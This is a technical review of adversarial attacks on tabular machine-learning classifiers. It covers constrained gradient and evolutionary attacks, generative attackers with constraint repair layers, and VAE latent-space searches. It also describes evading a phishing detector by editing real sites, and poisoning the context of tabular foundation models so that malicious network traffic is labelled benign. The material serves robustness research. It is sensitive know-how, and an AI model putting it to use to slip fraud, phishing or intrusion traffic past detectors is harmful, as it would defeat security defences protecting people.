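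In a test on 11 real phishing websites, the researchers ran each attack on a site's features, then tried to edit the site's address and code to match the altered row. In one case, they had to lengthen the address from 112 to 113 characters, remove one digit and add an email function, which they hid in code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and the detector missed it.

This worked for up to about 55% of the sites. The mined rules did not help, because the program had not found the subtle relations between different proportions of links that made some rows impossible to build. CaFA did as well without the rules, when it only kept the number of altered columns low.

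### Attacks on tabular foundation models

The Luxembourg group also published TabularBench (2024), a benchmark that supplies datasets, their rules and trained models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used three of TabularBench's datasets to test a newer kind of classifier.

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pre-trained on many synthetic tables. It receives labelled rows as context, along with the rows to classify, and predicts the missing labels without training on the new dataset. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known examples. Djilani and colleagues gave each up to 10,000 context rows and altered only the rows to classify. The table shows percentage accuracy on the attacked class before and after CAA.

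| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. TabICL's accuracy on phishing addresses was still 82.9% after the gradient stage, CAPGD, but fell to 20.2% after the evolutionary search, so testing with CAPGD alone would have made the model look robust. As a defence, Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with adversarial ones, which raised robust accuracy on loans from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%.

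This comparison omits CaFA because Djilani and colleagues could not apply it to these datasets: CaFA's mining program cannot handle so many constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test CAA, so it is unclear which attack is stronger.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a later version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost, on two datasets of network traffic. They trained a surrogate on each model's output probabilities and attacked it with a form of PGD that uses momentum and shrinking steps taken from CAPGD. But the attack can change any column and enforces no relations between columns, so its success rates don't show whether such traffic could exist.

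As a useful control, the study also tested random noise of the same maximum size as each attack. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabPFN-2.5 changed up to 38 percentage points more predictions than noise did. For TabICL, the advantage was 35 points at a small maximum size but only 0.6 points at the largest, because almost any change that large altered the prediction. On N-BaIoT, the advantage reached 51 to 54 points for all three models. The VAE experiments on event logs lacked a comparable control for reconstruction error.

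Foundation models also have a weakness that other classifiers lack, because an attacker may be able to tamper with their context. Nassiri and colleagues inserted ten rows with an artificial pattern and a false "benign" label among 2,000 context rows from CIC-IDS2017. TabPFN-2.5 then misclassified 95.9% of malicious rows carrying the pattern as benign, and TabICL misclassified 99.7%. This attack requires much more access than altering one's own row.

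### Trees, rules and unlikely rows

CAPGD and CaFA need gradients, which decision trees don't provide, so on a random forest or XGBoost CAA amounts to MOEVA alone. Either this direct search or an attack transferred from a surrogate model can be stronger, depending on the dataset, so a fair test of a tree model needs both. Djilani and colleagues took loan rows that CAA had altered to fool VIME, one of the neural networks, and submitted them to the random forest. The forest's accuracy fell to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under direct search. On phishing addresses, direct search lowered the forest's accuracy to 48.3%, while no transferred attack got it below 76%.

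Writing the rules takes labour and knowledge of the domain, such as knowing that a loan's amount, rate and length determine its instalment. The botnet data needed 360 such rules. A missing rule makes an attack look more successful than it is. Mining the rules from data saves labour but introduces the errors that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured.

Even a complete list of constraints only separates possible rows from impossible ones. Suppose an attack leaves the loan applicant's age and employment type alone, cuts her income to 12,000, lowers her average transaction to 2 and raises her maximum to 600. The new row satisfies every constraint, and its L2 distance from the original is about 0.45, within CAA's budget. But few salaried people earn so little, and fewer still also have such a small average transaction and such a large maximum. A clerk or an automatic screen for odd applications might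 stop it immediately.

The penalties in CPGD, MOEVA and CAA don't depend on how common a row is. CaFA's mined rules may capture some of this, because a rule that can fail for up to 1% of the training data may describe what is usual rather than what is possible, but a row still only passes or fails each rule. A VAE, by contrast, would seldom decode a very unusual row, but it might well return one in which an average exceeds the corresponding maximum. In 2024, researchers began to combine constraint enforcement with generation by building a repair step into the generative model itself, and a 2026 comparison tested VAE latent search against attacks that change the columns directly.

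## 2024: generative models trained to attack, and the constraint repair layer

Search attacks such as MOEVA run a new search for every row. A trained generator avoids this, but its output can violate the data's constraints. In 2024, researchers at Luxembourg, Oxford and elsewhere trained generators to attack classifiers and added a layer that repairs any violations in the output.

### TVAE

The VAE they used was TVAE (tabular variational autoencoder), which was introduced alongside CTGAN in 2019. It differs from a plain VAE mainly in how it encodes numeric columns, whose distributions often have several peaks. Incomes at the bank might cluster around 20,000 for part-time workers and 60,000 for full-time workers. A decoder that fits one Gaussian to both groups may centre it near 40,000, an income hardly anyone has.

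TVAE treats each peak separately:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the column, with roughly one Gaussian for each peak.
2. For each value, compute the probability that each Gaussian produced it, and draw one Gaussian at random with those probabilities.
3. Replace the value with a one-hot vector for the chosen Gaussian and a number a for the position within it, where a = (value − mean) / (4 · standard deviation).

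Suppose the two income peaks have standard deviations of 5,000 and 8,000. The loan applicant's income of 52,000 almost certainly belongs to the second peak, and her position in it is (52,000 − 60,000) / 32,000 = −0.25. Her income therefore enters the network as −0.25, 0, 1.

The decoder returns a probability for each peak, a Gaussian for the position, and a probability for each category of a categorical column. As in HI-VAE, the columns are independent once the code is fixed, so TVAE can still generate a row whose average transaction is above its maximum.

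This encoding helps a model reproduce the shape of a column, but it can make small, controlled changes harder. If the decoder returns the right position but the wrong peak, the applicant's income becomes 20,000 − 0.25 · 20,000 = 15,000.

TVAE remains in use. *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Del Gobbo, 2025) compared six generators on one energy dataset. When expanding 1,000 real rows to 10,000, a TVAE produced the most useful data for training predictive models.

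### Training a generator to attack

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, adapted TVAE and three GANs to generate adversarial samples. They followed a 2018 image attack in which a GAN's generator receives an image and outputs a perturbation. Other researchers had already applied that design to malware and network traffic, but their methods kept the samples realistic by changing only features that do not affect the others, which limits the possible attacks.

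The three GANs were CTGAN, TableGAN and WGAN. WGAN is the oldest, and its second network scores how realistic each row is instead of classifying it as real or fake. Dyrmishi and colleagues removed the parts of CTGAN and TableGAN that control which categories or labels the generator produces.

An ordinary generator turns random noise into a new row. The attacking version receives an original row x and returns an altered row, and training minimises

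L = L_gen − α · L_adv + β · L_pert

L_gen is the model's usual training loss. L_adv is the classifier's loss on the altered row, so subtracting it rewards misclassification. L_pert is the size of the change, and α and β set the balance among the three terms.

The bank's classifier gave the loan applicant's true label a probability of 0.82, a loss of about 0.2. To change the prediction, the generator has to push that probability below 0.5, which raises the loss above about 0.7. If α and β are equal and L_gen stays the same, a change that barely crosses the boundary lowers the total when its size is below about 0.5. If β is twice α, the size has to be below about 0.25. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 for both weights.

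For AdvTVAE, the attacking version of TVAE, L_gen includes the reconstruction loss, so both this loss and L_pert pull the output towards the original row. In a GAN, only L_pert does this, because the usual GAN loss rewards any row that looks real.

Training requires the classifier's gradient, so the method cannot attack a random forest directly. Once trained, the generator no longer needs access to the classifier, but it was trained to fool only that one. Nothing in the loss keeps immutable features fixed, and an attack that changes them can still count as successful.

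### The constraint repair layer

To make the output obey the rules, Dyrmishi and colleagues added a layer from Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*. It accepts any rule that compares a weighted sum of numeric columns with a constant. The rule about transactions, for example, becomes

maximum − average ≥ 0

The layer goes through the columns in an order that the user chooses. For each column, it computes the lowest and highest values that the rules allow, given the columns it has already processed, and clips the generated value to that range:

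repaired value = min( max( generated value, lower bound ), upper bound )

If the generator returns an average of 230 and a maximum of 200, the result depends on the order:

| | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Generated row | 230 | 200 |
| Repaired, average first | 230 | 230 |
| Repaired, maximum first | 200 | 200 |

Clipping one column at a time could leave a later column with no valid value. Suppose the bank also caps every transaction at 220. If the layer processed the average first and left it at 230, the maximum would have to be at least 230 and at most 220. Before training, the layer therefore combines the rules to find what they imply for the earlier columns. From "average ≤ maximum" and "maximum ≤ 220", it derives "average ≤ 220". When it repairs the sample, it lowers the average to 220 and then raises the maximum to 220.

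Stoian and colleagues prove that the output satisfies every rule as long as the rules do not contradict each other. They also prove that the repair is minimal, meaning that no other valid row is at least as close to the generated one in every column. Several different repairs can meet this standard, and some are closer to the generated row than others in straight-line distance. Changing both values to 215 meets it at a distance of 21, compared with 30 for either repair in the table.

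The column order can also protect immutable features. If an attacker copies these features from the original row and puts them first, the layer never changes them, because the original row's other values are a legal way to fill the remaining columns. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random order, which gives no such protection.

A possible drawback is that repaired values end up exactly on the boundary. Real customers rarely have an average transaction equal to their maximum, since every transaction would have to be the same size. A table with many such rows could look suspicious even though each row is valid.

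### How often generators break the rules

Stoian and colleagues tested five generators on six datasets, with between 4 and 31 rules each. Without repair, TVAE broke at least one rule in the following share of rows:

| Dataset | Content | Rows breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| URL | phishing and legitimate web addresses | 3.0% |
| LCLD | loans | 3.9% |
| News | online news articles | 50.3% |
| HELOC | home equity credit | 55.5% |
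| FSP | faults in steel plates | 66.4% |
| WiDS | intensive care patients | 99.9% |

The other generators were no more reliable. Every loan row that WGAN produced broke at least one constraint. With the repair layer, all five models had a violation rate of zero on every dataset.

A row fails if it breaks a single rule, so TVAE may have learned something about intensive care patients despite the rate for them. If a dataset has 30 rules and a generator breaks each one independently in 20% of rows, only about one row in 800 satisfies them all.

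An attacker could discard invalid rows and generate more, but this is slow when nearly all rows are invalid. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports cases where every generated row broke a rule, and 24 hours of generating and discarding produced no usable sample.

Their paper also extends the layer to rules containing "or" and "if". The 2024 layer gives each column one continuous range, which does not work if a lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans. The new version, the disjunctive refinement layer, allows several separate ranges and moves an invalid value to the nearest permitted one, so a generated term of 45 months becomes 36. One real rule in their house-price data is that homes in certain postcodes cost more than 400,000 dollars.

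The table gives TVAE's violation rates on four of the five datasets. Some of the rates without repair differ from those reported in 2024, when all the rules were linear inequalities.

| Dataset | No repair | 2024 layer | 2025 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0% |
| LCLD | 10.3% | 5.8% | 0% |
| HELOC | 44.9% | 0% | 0% |
| House prices | 100% | 13.0% | 0% |

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the new layer on data generation, not on attacks. Neither layer can enforce the instalment formula that CAPGD repairs, because the formula is not a weighted sum of columns.

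Equations of this kind are the hardest rules for generators to satisfy. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, tested TVAE and three other generators on seven datasets. On the five datasets with equations, 98.2% to 100% of rows broke at least one equation, averaged over the four generators. TVAE broke rules about which categories can occur together in 19.0% of rows, compared with 3.1% for TabDDPM, a diffusion model. But TVAE's rows were much closer than TabDDPM's to satisfying linear inequalities, so using a newer generator does not remove the need for repair.

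In their system, a language model proposes rules, and a program checks each one against the whole training table and keeps it only if at most 0.5% of the relevant rows break it. The system then repairs categories, equations and inequalities, in that order. When the researchers repaired inequalities before equations on a basketball dataset, fixing the equations broke some inequalities again in 24 of 36 runs. Repairing equations first left no violations of the retained rules. However, the system would not check any rule that the language model missed.

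### Results of the trained attackers

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked three neural networks on four datasets and averaged each result over five runs. They counted an altered row as a success if it fooled the classifier, obeyed the rules and stayed within a distance limit. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of original rows.

The next table compares these rates with each classifier's error on unaltered rows. The repaired AdvTVAE column gives the better result from two versions, one repaired during training and one repaired only at sampling. The AdvWGAN column gives the best result from three versions, including the one without repair.

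| Dataset and classifier | Unaltered rows | AdvTVAE | AdvTVAE, repaired | AdvWGAN, best | CPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TorchRLN | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| URL, VIME | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| WiDS, TorchRLN | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| WiDS, VIME | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
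| WiDS, TabTransformer | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| HELOC, TorchRLN | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| HELOC, VIME | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HELOC, TabTransformer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| FSP, TorchRLN | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| FSP, VIME | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| FSP, TabTransformer | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

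AdvTVAE without repair always scored below the classifier's ordinary error. With repair, it exceeded that error in four of the twelve cases, but only one of those results, 0.60 on HELOC, was a large improvement. AdvWGAN was the only trained attacker that was consistently strong on URL, HELOC and FSP. No generator exceeded the ordinary error on the intensive care data, with or without repair.

MOEVA had the highest rate in nine of the twelve cases, including two ties with CPGD. AdvWGAN came second on HELOC and FSP for all three classifiers, well ahead of the gradient attacks. Training a generator can therefore produce a useful attack on tabular classifiers, but this study gives little reason to choose a VAE.

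The gradient attack results are hard to reconcile with those of Simonetto and colleagues. Against TabTransformer on phishing addresses, they found CPGD almost useless and CAPGD very strong, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues found that CPGD succeeded on 85% of rows and CAPGD on 59%. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not discuss the difference, but the studies may have used different settings or rows. The ranking of attacks evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

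### How an attack can do worse than no attack

A trained generator's success rate can fall below the classifier's ordinary error rate. An attacker who left every row alone would match that error rate, because unaltered rows satisfy the constraints and have a distance of zero, so the ones the classifier already mislabels count as successes. The generator alters every row, including these, and can turn them into failures.

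In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 HELOC rows, TorchRLN mislabels 280 before any attack. AdvTVAE then alters the rows, and 555 of them break a rule, in line with TVAE's violation rate on this dataset. TorchRLN mislabels 178 of the other 445, so its error on valid rows rises from 28% to 40%. The attack's success rate is still only 0.18, because it is 178 of all 1,000 rows. The initial error rate of 0.28 and the success rate of 0.18 are the reported figures, but the breakdown of altered rows is invented.

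This explanation assumes that any misclassified row counts as a success for the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat the model's ordinary error rate as the rate an attack has to beat, which makes sense only if existing errors count. But they also write that the altered row must make the model change its prediction, and taken literally, this would give unaltered rows a score of zero.

Broken rules explain only some of AdvTVAE's failures. Repair raised the success rate from 0.00 to between 0.10 and 0.14 on intensive care data, where nearly all of TVAE's rows broke a rule. It made almost no difference on phishing addresses, where only 3% of TVAE's rows did, so AdvTVAE's rows there must mostly have been too far from the originals or correctly classified.

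Reconstruction error could easily put the generated rows too far from the originals. If a row has 60 scaled columns and the decoder is off by 0.02 in each, the L2 distance is already 0.15 before any attack. That would fail under the limit of 0.05 in the paper's definition of success, but pass under the limit of 0.5 given above the results. The larger figure seems more likely, because the Luxembourg group also used 0.5 to test CAA, but the difference could change how one reads AdvTVAE's result. Running TVAE without the adversarial loss would have shown how many rows fail from reconstruction error alone.

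Another cause may be the encoding of peaks, which is the same in CTGAN and TVAE. These two models produced the weakest attackers on phishing addresses. Dyrmishi and colleagues found WGAN's success surprising, since it is older and not always the best at generating data. But an attacker has to make a small change to a particular row, and a model that is good at generating varied new rows may not be good at making such changes.

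### Repair during training or only at sampling

The layer is differentiable, so it can be part of the network during training, and the generator can learn from the repaired rows. If the layer lowers an average of 230 to the maximum of 200, the repaired average depends on the maximum, so the gradient passes to the maximum column instead of the average column. The layer can also be left out of training and used only to repair finished samples, which works even if the user cannot retrain the generator.

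For ordinary data generation, repair during training usually worked better than repair only at sampling. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic rows, tested them on real ones, and measured classification quality with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. With TVAE's rows, the average F1 was 0.497 without repair, 0.507 with repair during training and 0.495 with repair only at sampling. Some other generators had larger gains.

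The attacks showed no such advantage. Across the four generators, three classifiers and four datasets, repair at sampling raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases and repair during training in 37. Compared directly, repair at sampling did better in 20 cases and repair during training in 15, with 13 ties. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the layer is more successful in training and call for research into why, but their results do not support that conclusion. Many of the differences are only a few percentage points, and they do not report how much the five runs varied.

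The two approaches can also differ sharply on a single task. AdvTVAE's best result, 0.60 on HELOC, came from repair during training, while repair at sampling gave 0.32. Against the same classifier, AdvWGAN did better with repair at sampling (0.93) than with repair during training (0.46).

### Are trained attackers faster?

Dyrmishi and colleagues present speed as the main attraction of trained attackers, particularly for adversarial training, in which a defender needs large numbers of adversarial samples. They measured how long each generator takes:

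| Generator | Training, HELOC | Training, WiDS | Sampling, HELOC | Sampling, WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTVAE | 1.22 min | 9.33 min | 0.16 s | 29.41 s |
| AdvTVAE, repair in training | 2.38 min | 20.67 min | 0.16 s | 29.20 s |
| AdvWGAN | 3.88 min | 5.17 min | under 0.01 s | 0.10 s |
| AdvWGAN, repair in training | 6.53 min | 24.53 min | under 0.01 s | 0.16 s |

Repair adds at most 0.12 seconds to sampling time for any generator and dataset, but it can make training more than four times as long. AdvTVAE took almost 300 times as long as AdvWGAN to produce its WiDS samples. AdvCTGAN was just as slow, so the likely cause is the conversion to and from peaks that both models use.

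The study gives no times for CPGD, CAPGD or MOEVA, so it does not show that trained attackers are faster. Simonetto and colleagues reported that MOEVA took 64 to 77 seconds against two networks on the intensive care data, but they may have used different hardware and a different number of rows. AdvWGAN would probably be faster if only its sampling time were counted.

The comparison changes when training time is included. Training the generator takes minutes and has to be repeated many times to find good values of α and β, and a new classifier means starting again. In adversarial training, the classifier keeps changing, so a defender would have to keep retraining the generator or accept samples aimed at an outdated version of the classifier.

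## 2025: optimising in the latent space of a mixed-input autoencoder

AdvTVAE alters each row in a single pass through a trained network. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He et al.) instead searches the latent space separately for each row, as earlier methods did. It was posted in July 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026.

AdvTVAE was an earlier VAE attack designed for tabular data, although they write that none existed before theirs. REVISE had also followed a classifier's gradient through a VAE for mixed-type data in 2019, but its purpose was to explain decisions. Unlike REVISE, the new attack uses a VAE trained to separate the labels, takes its loss from Carlini and Wagner, and penalises distance in the latent space instead of in the columns.

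The attacker needs white-box access to the target. He and colleagues tested an ordinary neural network, a TabTransformer and a soft decision tree. A soft decision tree sends each row down every branch with different weights, so it has a gradient, unlike an ordinary tree. They also trained the VAE on the training and validation rows of each dataset. A bank testing its own classifier has both the model access and the data, but an outsider rarely would.

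### The encoder and decoder

The encoder first processes categorical and numeric columns separately. It gives each category a learned embedding, so salaried might become (0.2, 0.9) and self-employed (0.8, 0.1). Numeric columns are standardised, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the column's average, and then pass through their own layers.

The network joins the results and feeds them to shared layers, which can learn relationships between columns, such as how income varies with employment type. The last layer returns the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of the code.

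The decoder returns a probability for every category in a categorical column and a single number for a numeric column. It treats every numeric column as Gaussian, whereas HI-VAE has special distributions for counts and positive numbers. The decoded loan applicant could therefore have 1.6 open loans or a negative average transaction.

A third component, the classification head, predicts the row's label from its code. This trains the encoder to put applicants who repay and those who default in different parts of the latent space. Some VAEs instead take the label as an extra input, so that a user can request a row with a particular label. He et al. saw no need for this, because their attack succeeds with any wrong label.

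### Four terms in the training loss

Training minimises

numeric error + category error + β · KL + α · classification error

The numeric error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. The category error and the classification error are both cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. The KL term is the same as in any VAE. The following invented figures show how much parts of the loan row might add, if the standard deviation of income is 20,000, β is 0.001 and α is 1:

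| Term | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | income of 50,500 instead of 52,000 | 0.075² = 0.006 |
| Category error | probability of 0.90 for salaried | 0.105 |
| KL | one coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 | 0.001 · 2.3 = 0.002 |
| Classification error | probability of 0.82 for "will repay" | 0.198 |

He and colleagues set α to 1 throughout and chose β for each dataset, between 0.0001 and 0.01. A standard VAE gives the KL term a weight of 1. With such small weights the term can't have much effect, although they claim it provides a probabilistic guarantee that decoded rows stay on the manifold. In the example, a coordinate far from the prior adds less to the loss than an error of 0.05 standard deviations in one numeric column, so training does little to close the gaps between codes.

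Compression does not always keep the rows on the manifold. The latent code has 16 numbers for Adult, which has 12 columns, and 8 numbers for Electricity, a dataset on electricity prices with 8 columns. A low β and a long code help the VAE rebuild rows accurately, but they may leave regions of the latent space where a step away from a real row's code decodes to an implausible row.

### The attack

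After training, the attacker freezes the VAE and does the following for each row:

1. Encode the row and take the mean code z, without adding noise.
2. Set the perturbation δ to zero.
3. Decode z + δ and pass the result to the target classifier.
4. Compute the attack loss.
5. Change δ in the direction that lowers the loss and return to step 3. Stop after 300 rounds, or when δ has almost stopped changing.
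6. Decode the final z + δ and take the likeliest category in each categorical column.

Using the mean code makes the attack repeatable. He and colleagues leave a version that averages over several random codes to future work.

The attack loss is

λ · max( Z_y − max Z_i + κ, 0 ) + ‖δ‖²

where Z_y is the classifier's logit for the true label, max Z_i is the largest logit among the other labels, and λ and κ are settings. The loan applicant's logits are 2.0 for "will repay" and 0.5 for "will default", so the margin between them is 1.5. If decoding her mean code leaves the logits unchanged and λ is 1 and κ is 0, the loss starts at 1.5. Suppose that δ grows to a length of 0.5 and the logits become 1.3 and 0.7. The margin is now 0.6, the squared length is 0.25, and the loss has fallen to 0.85.

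The margin term is one of seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner considered for image attacks. It drops to zero once the classifier predicts the wrong label, after which the attack only reduces the distance, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. With cross-entropy, PGD's usual loss, the attack would keep increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

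The margin term reaches zero only when the wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by at least κ. He and colleagues set κ to 0 because they wanted the smallest change that flips the prediction.

### The cost of fixing λ

The other setting, λ, decides how much success is worth compared with distance, and a value that is too low can stop the attack early. Suppose the margin starts at m and falls by g for every unit that the code moves. After a distance r, and before the label changes, the loss is

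λ · (m − g · r) + r²

This is lowest at r = λ · g / 2. The decision boundary lies at r = m / g, so the attack reaches it only if λ is at least 2m / g².

For the loan applicant, m is 1.5. If g is also 1.5, she would have to move 1.0 to reach the boundary, but with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at a move of 0.75. The attack stops there with a margin of 0.375, so the bank's classifier still gives the correct label. Raising λ to 1.34 would have moved her across the boundary.

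Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by using a binary search to find a suitable constant. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library of attacks and defences whose implementation does the same and abandons the search only when the constant exceeds an upper limit. The search is slow, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions that fixing the constant can speed up the attack.

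He and colleagues fixed λ at 1 for every dataset and classifier, which was the top of the range they tested (0.1 to 1). Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate against the ordinary neural network on Adult from 52% to 67%, and the average latent distance from 0.45 to 0.85. Some of the failures at λ = 1 may therefore be rows where the attack stopped too soon. He and colleagues recommend values of 0.7 to 0.9 to keep the perturbations small.

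Their main experiment gives a success rate of 51% for the same dataset, classifier and λ. The gap could be due to a different learning rate or to the number of rounds, which they give as 300 in some places and 500 in others.

The formula and the published algorithm also differ in the distance term, where only the formula squares the length of δ. Without the square, the loss keeps falling until the boundary whenever λ · g is above 1, so the attack on the loan applicant would reach the boundary. The algorithm also returns the last δ it computed, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. When κ is 0, the best solution is an exact tie between two labels, and the last step can end on either side of that tie.

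### From probabilities to a category

During the attack, the decoder outputs a probability for each employment type, but the final row needs a single category. Suppose that at some point it outputs 0.60 for salaried, 0.40 for self-employed and 0 for unemployed. With the other columns at their current values, the margin for "will repay" would be 0.5 if the applicant were salaried and −1.0 if she were self-employed.

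| Employment type passed to the classifier | Margin for "will repay" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 salaried, 0.40 self-employed | 0.6 · 0.5 − 0.4 · 1.0 = −0.1 | will default |
| Salaried | 0.5 | will repay |

The calculation assumes that the classifier responds linearly to the mixture. The attack has fooled the classifier with an applicant who is 40% self-employed, so the margin term is zero and nothing pushes the probability of self-employed any higher. Taking the most likely category then makes her a salaried applicant again, and the classifier labels her correctly.

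A larger κ would help. If only the employment type can still change, requiring the wrong label to win by more than 0.25 forces the probability of self-employed above 0.5, so the switch survives. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that with κ at 0, a further slight perturbation may undo the misclassification. Replacing a 60% probability with certainty is more than a slight perturbation. The replacement can also help the attacker by turning a mixture that narrowly fails into a category that succeeds.

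He and colleagues write that the decoder picks the most likely category "during inference", but they don't state whether the classifier receives probabilities or a definite category in step 3. If it receives probabilities, some attacks will fail at the last step, as in the example. If it receives a definite category, the gradient cannot pass through the choice, because a small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change which category is most likely. The search would then have to rely on the numeric columns, and categories would change only as a side effect.

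The reported success rates are sound if He and colleagues scored the finished rows, because an attack that fails at the last step then counts as a failure. If they scored the mixtures, the reported successes include applicants who cannot exist.

A later attack, LCSA, shows one way to handle the problem. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, point out that tabular networks normally look up a category's embedding by its number, which blocks the gradient. They average the embeddings instead, weighted by the probabilities. With the embeddings given earlier, an applicant who is 60% salaried and 40% self-employed becomes

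0.6 · (0.2, 0.9) + 0.4 · (0.8, 0.1) = (0.44, 0.58)

When the search ends, LCSA picks the most likely category and checks the row again. It discards any row that the classifier no longer misclassifies or that exceeds the attack's limit on unlikely combinations of values. This keeps the gap between probabilities and categories from inflating the results, although the gap remains.

### How accurately the VAE rebuilds rows

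He and colleagues measured the VAE's reconstruction error on six datasets. Besides Adult, German Credit and Electricity, they used phishing addresses, PenDigits (handwritten digits recorded as pen coordinates) and Covertype (forest types). R² is the share of the variation in the numeric columns that the reconstruction preserves, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The last column is calculated from the category accuracies, assuming that errors in different columns are independent.

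| Dataset | Rows | Numeric columns | Categorical columns | R² | Category accuracy | Rows with a changed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 4 | 8 | 0.968 | 98.6% | about 10% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 57 | 29 | 0.832 | 95.5% | about 73% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 8 | 11 | 0.788 | 73.9% | about 96% |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 7 | 1 | 0.944 | 99.9% | about 0.1% |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 10 | 44 | 0.971 | 99.99% | about 0.4% |
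| PenDigits | 10,992 | 16 | 0 | 0.942 | none to rebuild | none |

An accuracy of 95.5% over 29 columns means an average of 1.3 wrong categories per row on phishing addresses, before the attacker changes anything. The average is 0.1 on Adult and 2.9 on German Credit. Errors probably cluster in certain rows, so the share of changed rows may be lower than it would be with independent errors, but clustering does not affect these averages.

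The accuracy figures can also overstate how well the VAE reconstructs its inputs. If 95% of phishing addresses have the same value in a yes-or-no column, a decoder that always returns this value is right 95% of the time, but wrong on every row with the other value.

Numeric errors on German Credit are also large, typically about 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 on Adult. If applicants' incomes had a standard deviation of 20,000, these errors would be about 9,300 and 3,500.

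He and colleagues attribute the poor result on German Credit, and the attack's low success there, to the small number of rows. Short training may also have contributed. They made 100 passes through the 800 training rows in batches of 512, so the network was updated only about 200 times, compared with about 9,600 on Adult. They list code length, layer width and β as the settings they tuned, but not the number of passes. Longer training might therefore have helped, although with so few rows the network might also have memorised them.

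### What the classification head adds

To test the classification head, He and colleagues trained a second VAE on each dataset with α set to 0. They compared how well the two VAEs rebuilt the rows. They also measured how much accuracy a new classifier lost when trained on the rebuilt rows instead of the originals.

| Dataset | Numeric error, with head | Without | Category accuracy, with head | Without | Accuracy lost, with head | Without |
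|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.031 | 0.044 | 98.64% | 98.70% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Phishing | 0.149 | 0.211 | 95.52% | 95.29% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| German Credit | 0.216 | 0.252 | 73.88% | 72.15% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Electricity | 0.066 | 0.073 | 99.93% | 99.96% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Covertype | 0.030 | 0.050 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| PenDigits | 0.059 | 0.064 | none | none | 0.6 | 2.5 |

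The head lowered the numeric error on all six datasets, by 8% to 40%. It barely affected categories, where the VAE without it was slightly better on Adult and Electricity. The head also reduced the loss of accuracy on every dataset, by 18% to 77% according to He and colleagues' own figures, although they claim 43% to 82%.

It is a little surprising that the head improved reconstruction, since it gives the code a second purpose. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, and the study does not report how much results varied between training runs. The German Credit test set has only 200 rows, so a loss of 1.0 points is two rows and a loss of 3.5 points is seven.

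German Credit also shows that this accuracy measure is a poor guide to how well individual rows are rebuilt. The VAE got nearly three categories wrong in an average row, yet the classifier trained on its output lost only one percentage point of accuracy. Rebuilt rows can preserve the general pattern a classifier needs but misrepresent each applicant, and an attack has to preserve the applicant's details.

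The study does not compare attacks with and without the head, so the head's effect on success is unknown, and it might do some harm. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes for phishing addresses, the two labels overlapped without the head and formed distinct clusters with it. An attacker who pushes a code out of one cluster may first cross a region with few real rows and then enter the other cluster, where the decoder has learned to produce rows whose true label is different. Mathov and colleagues' embedding also separates labels and raises a similar concern.

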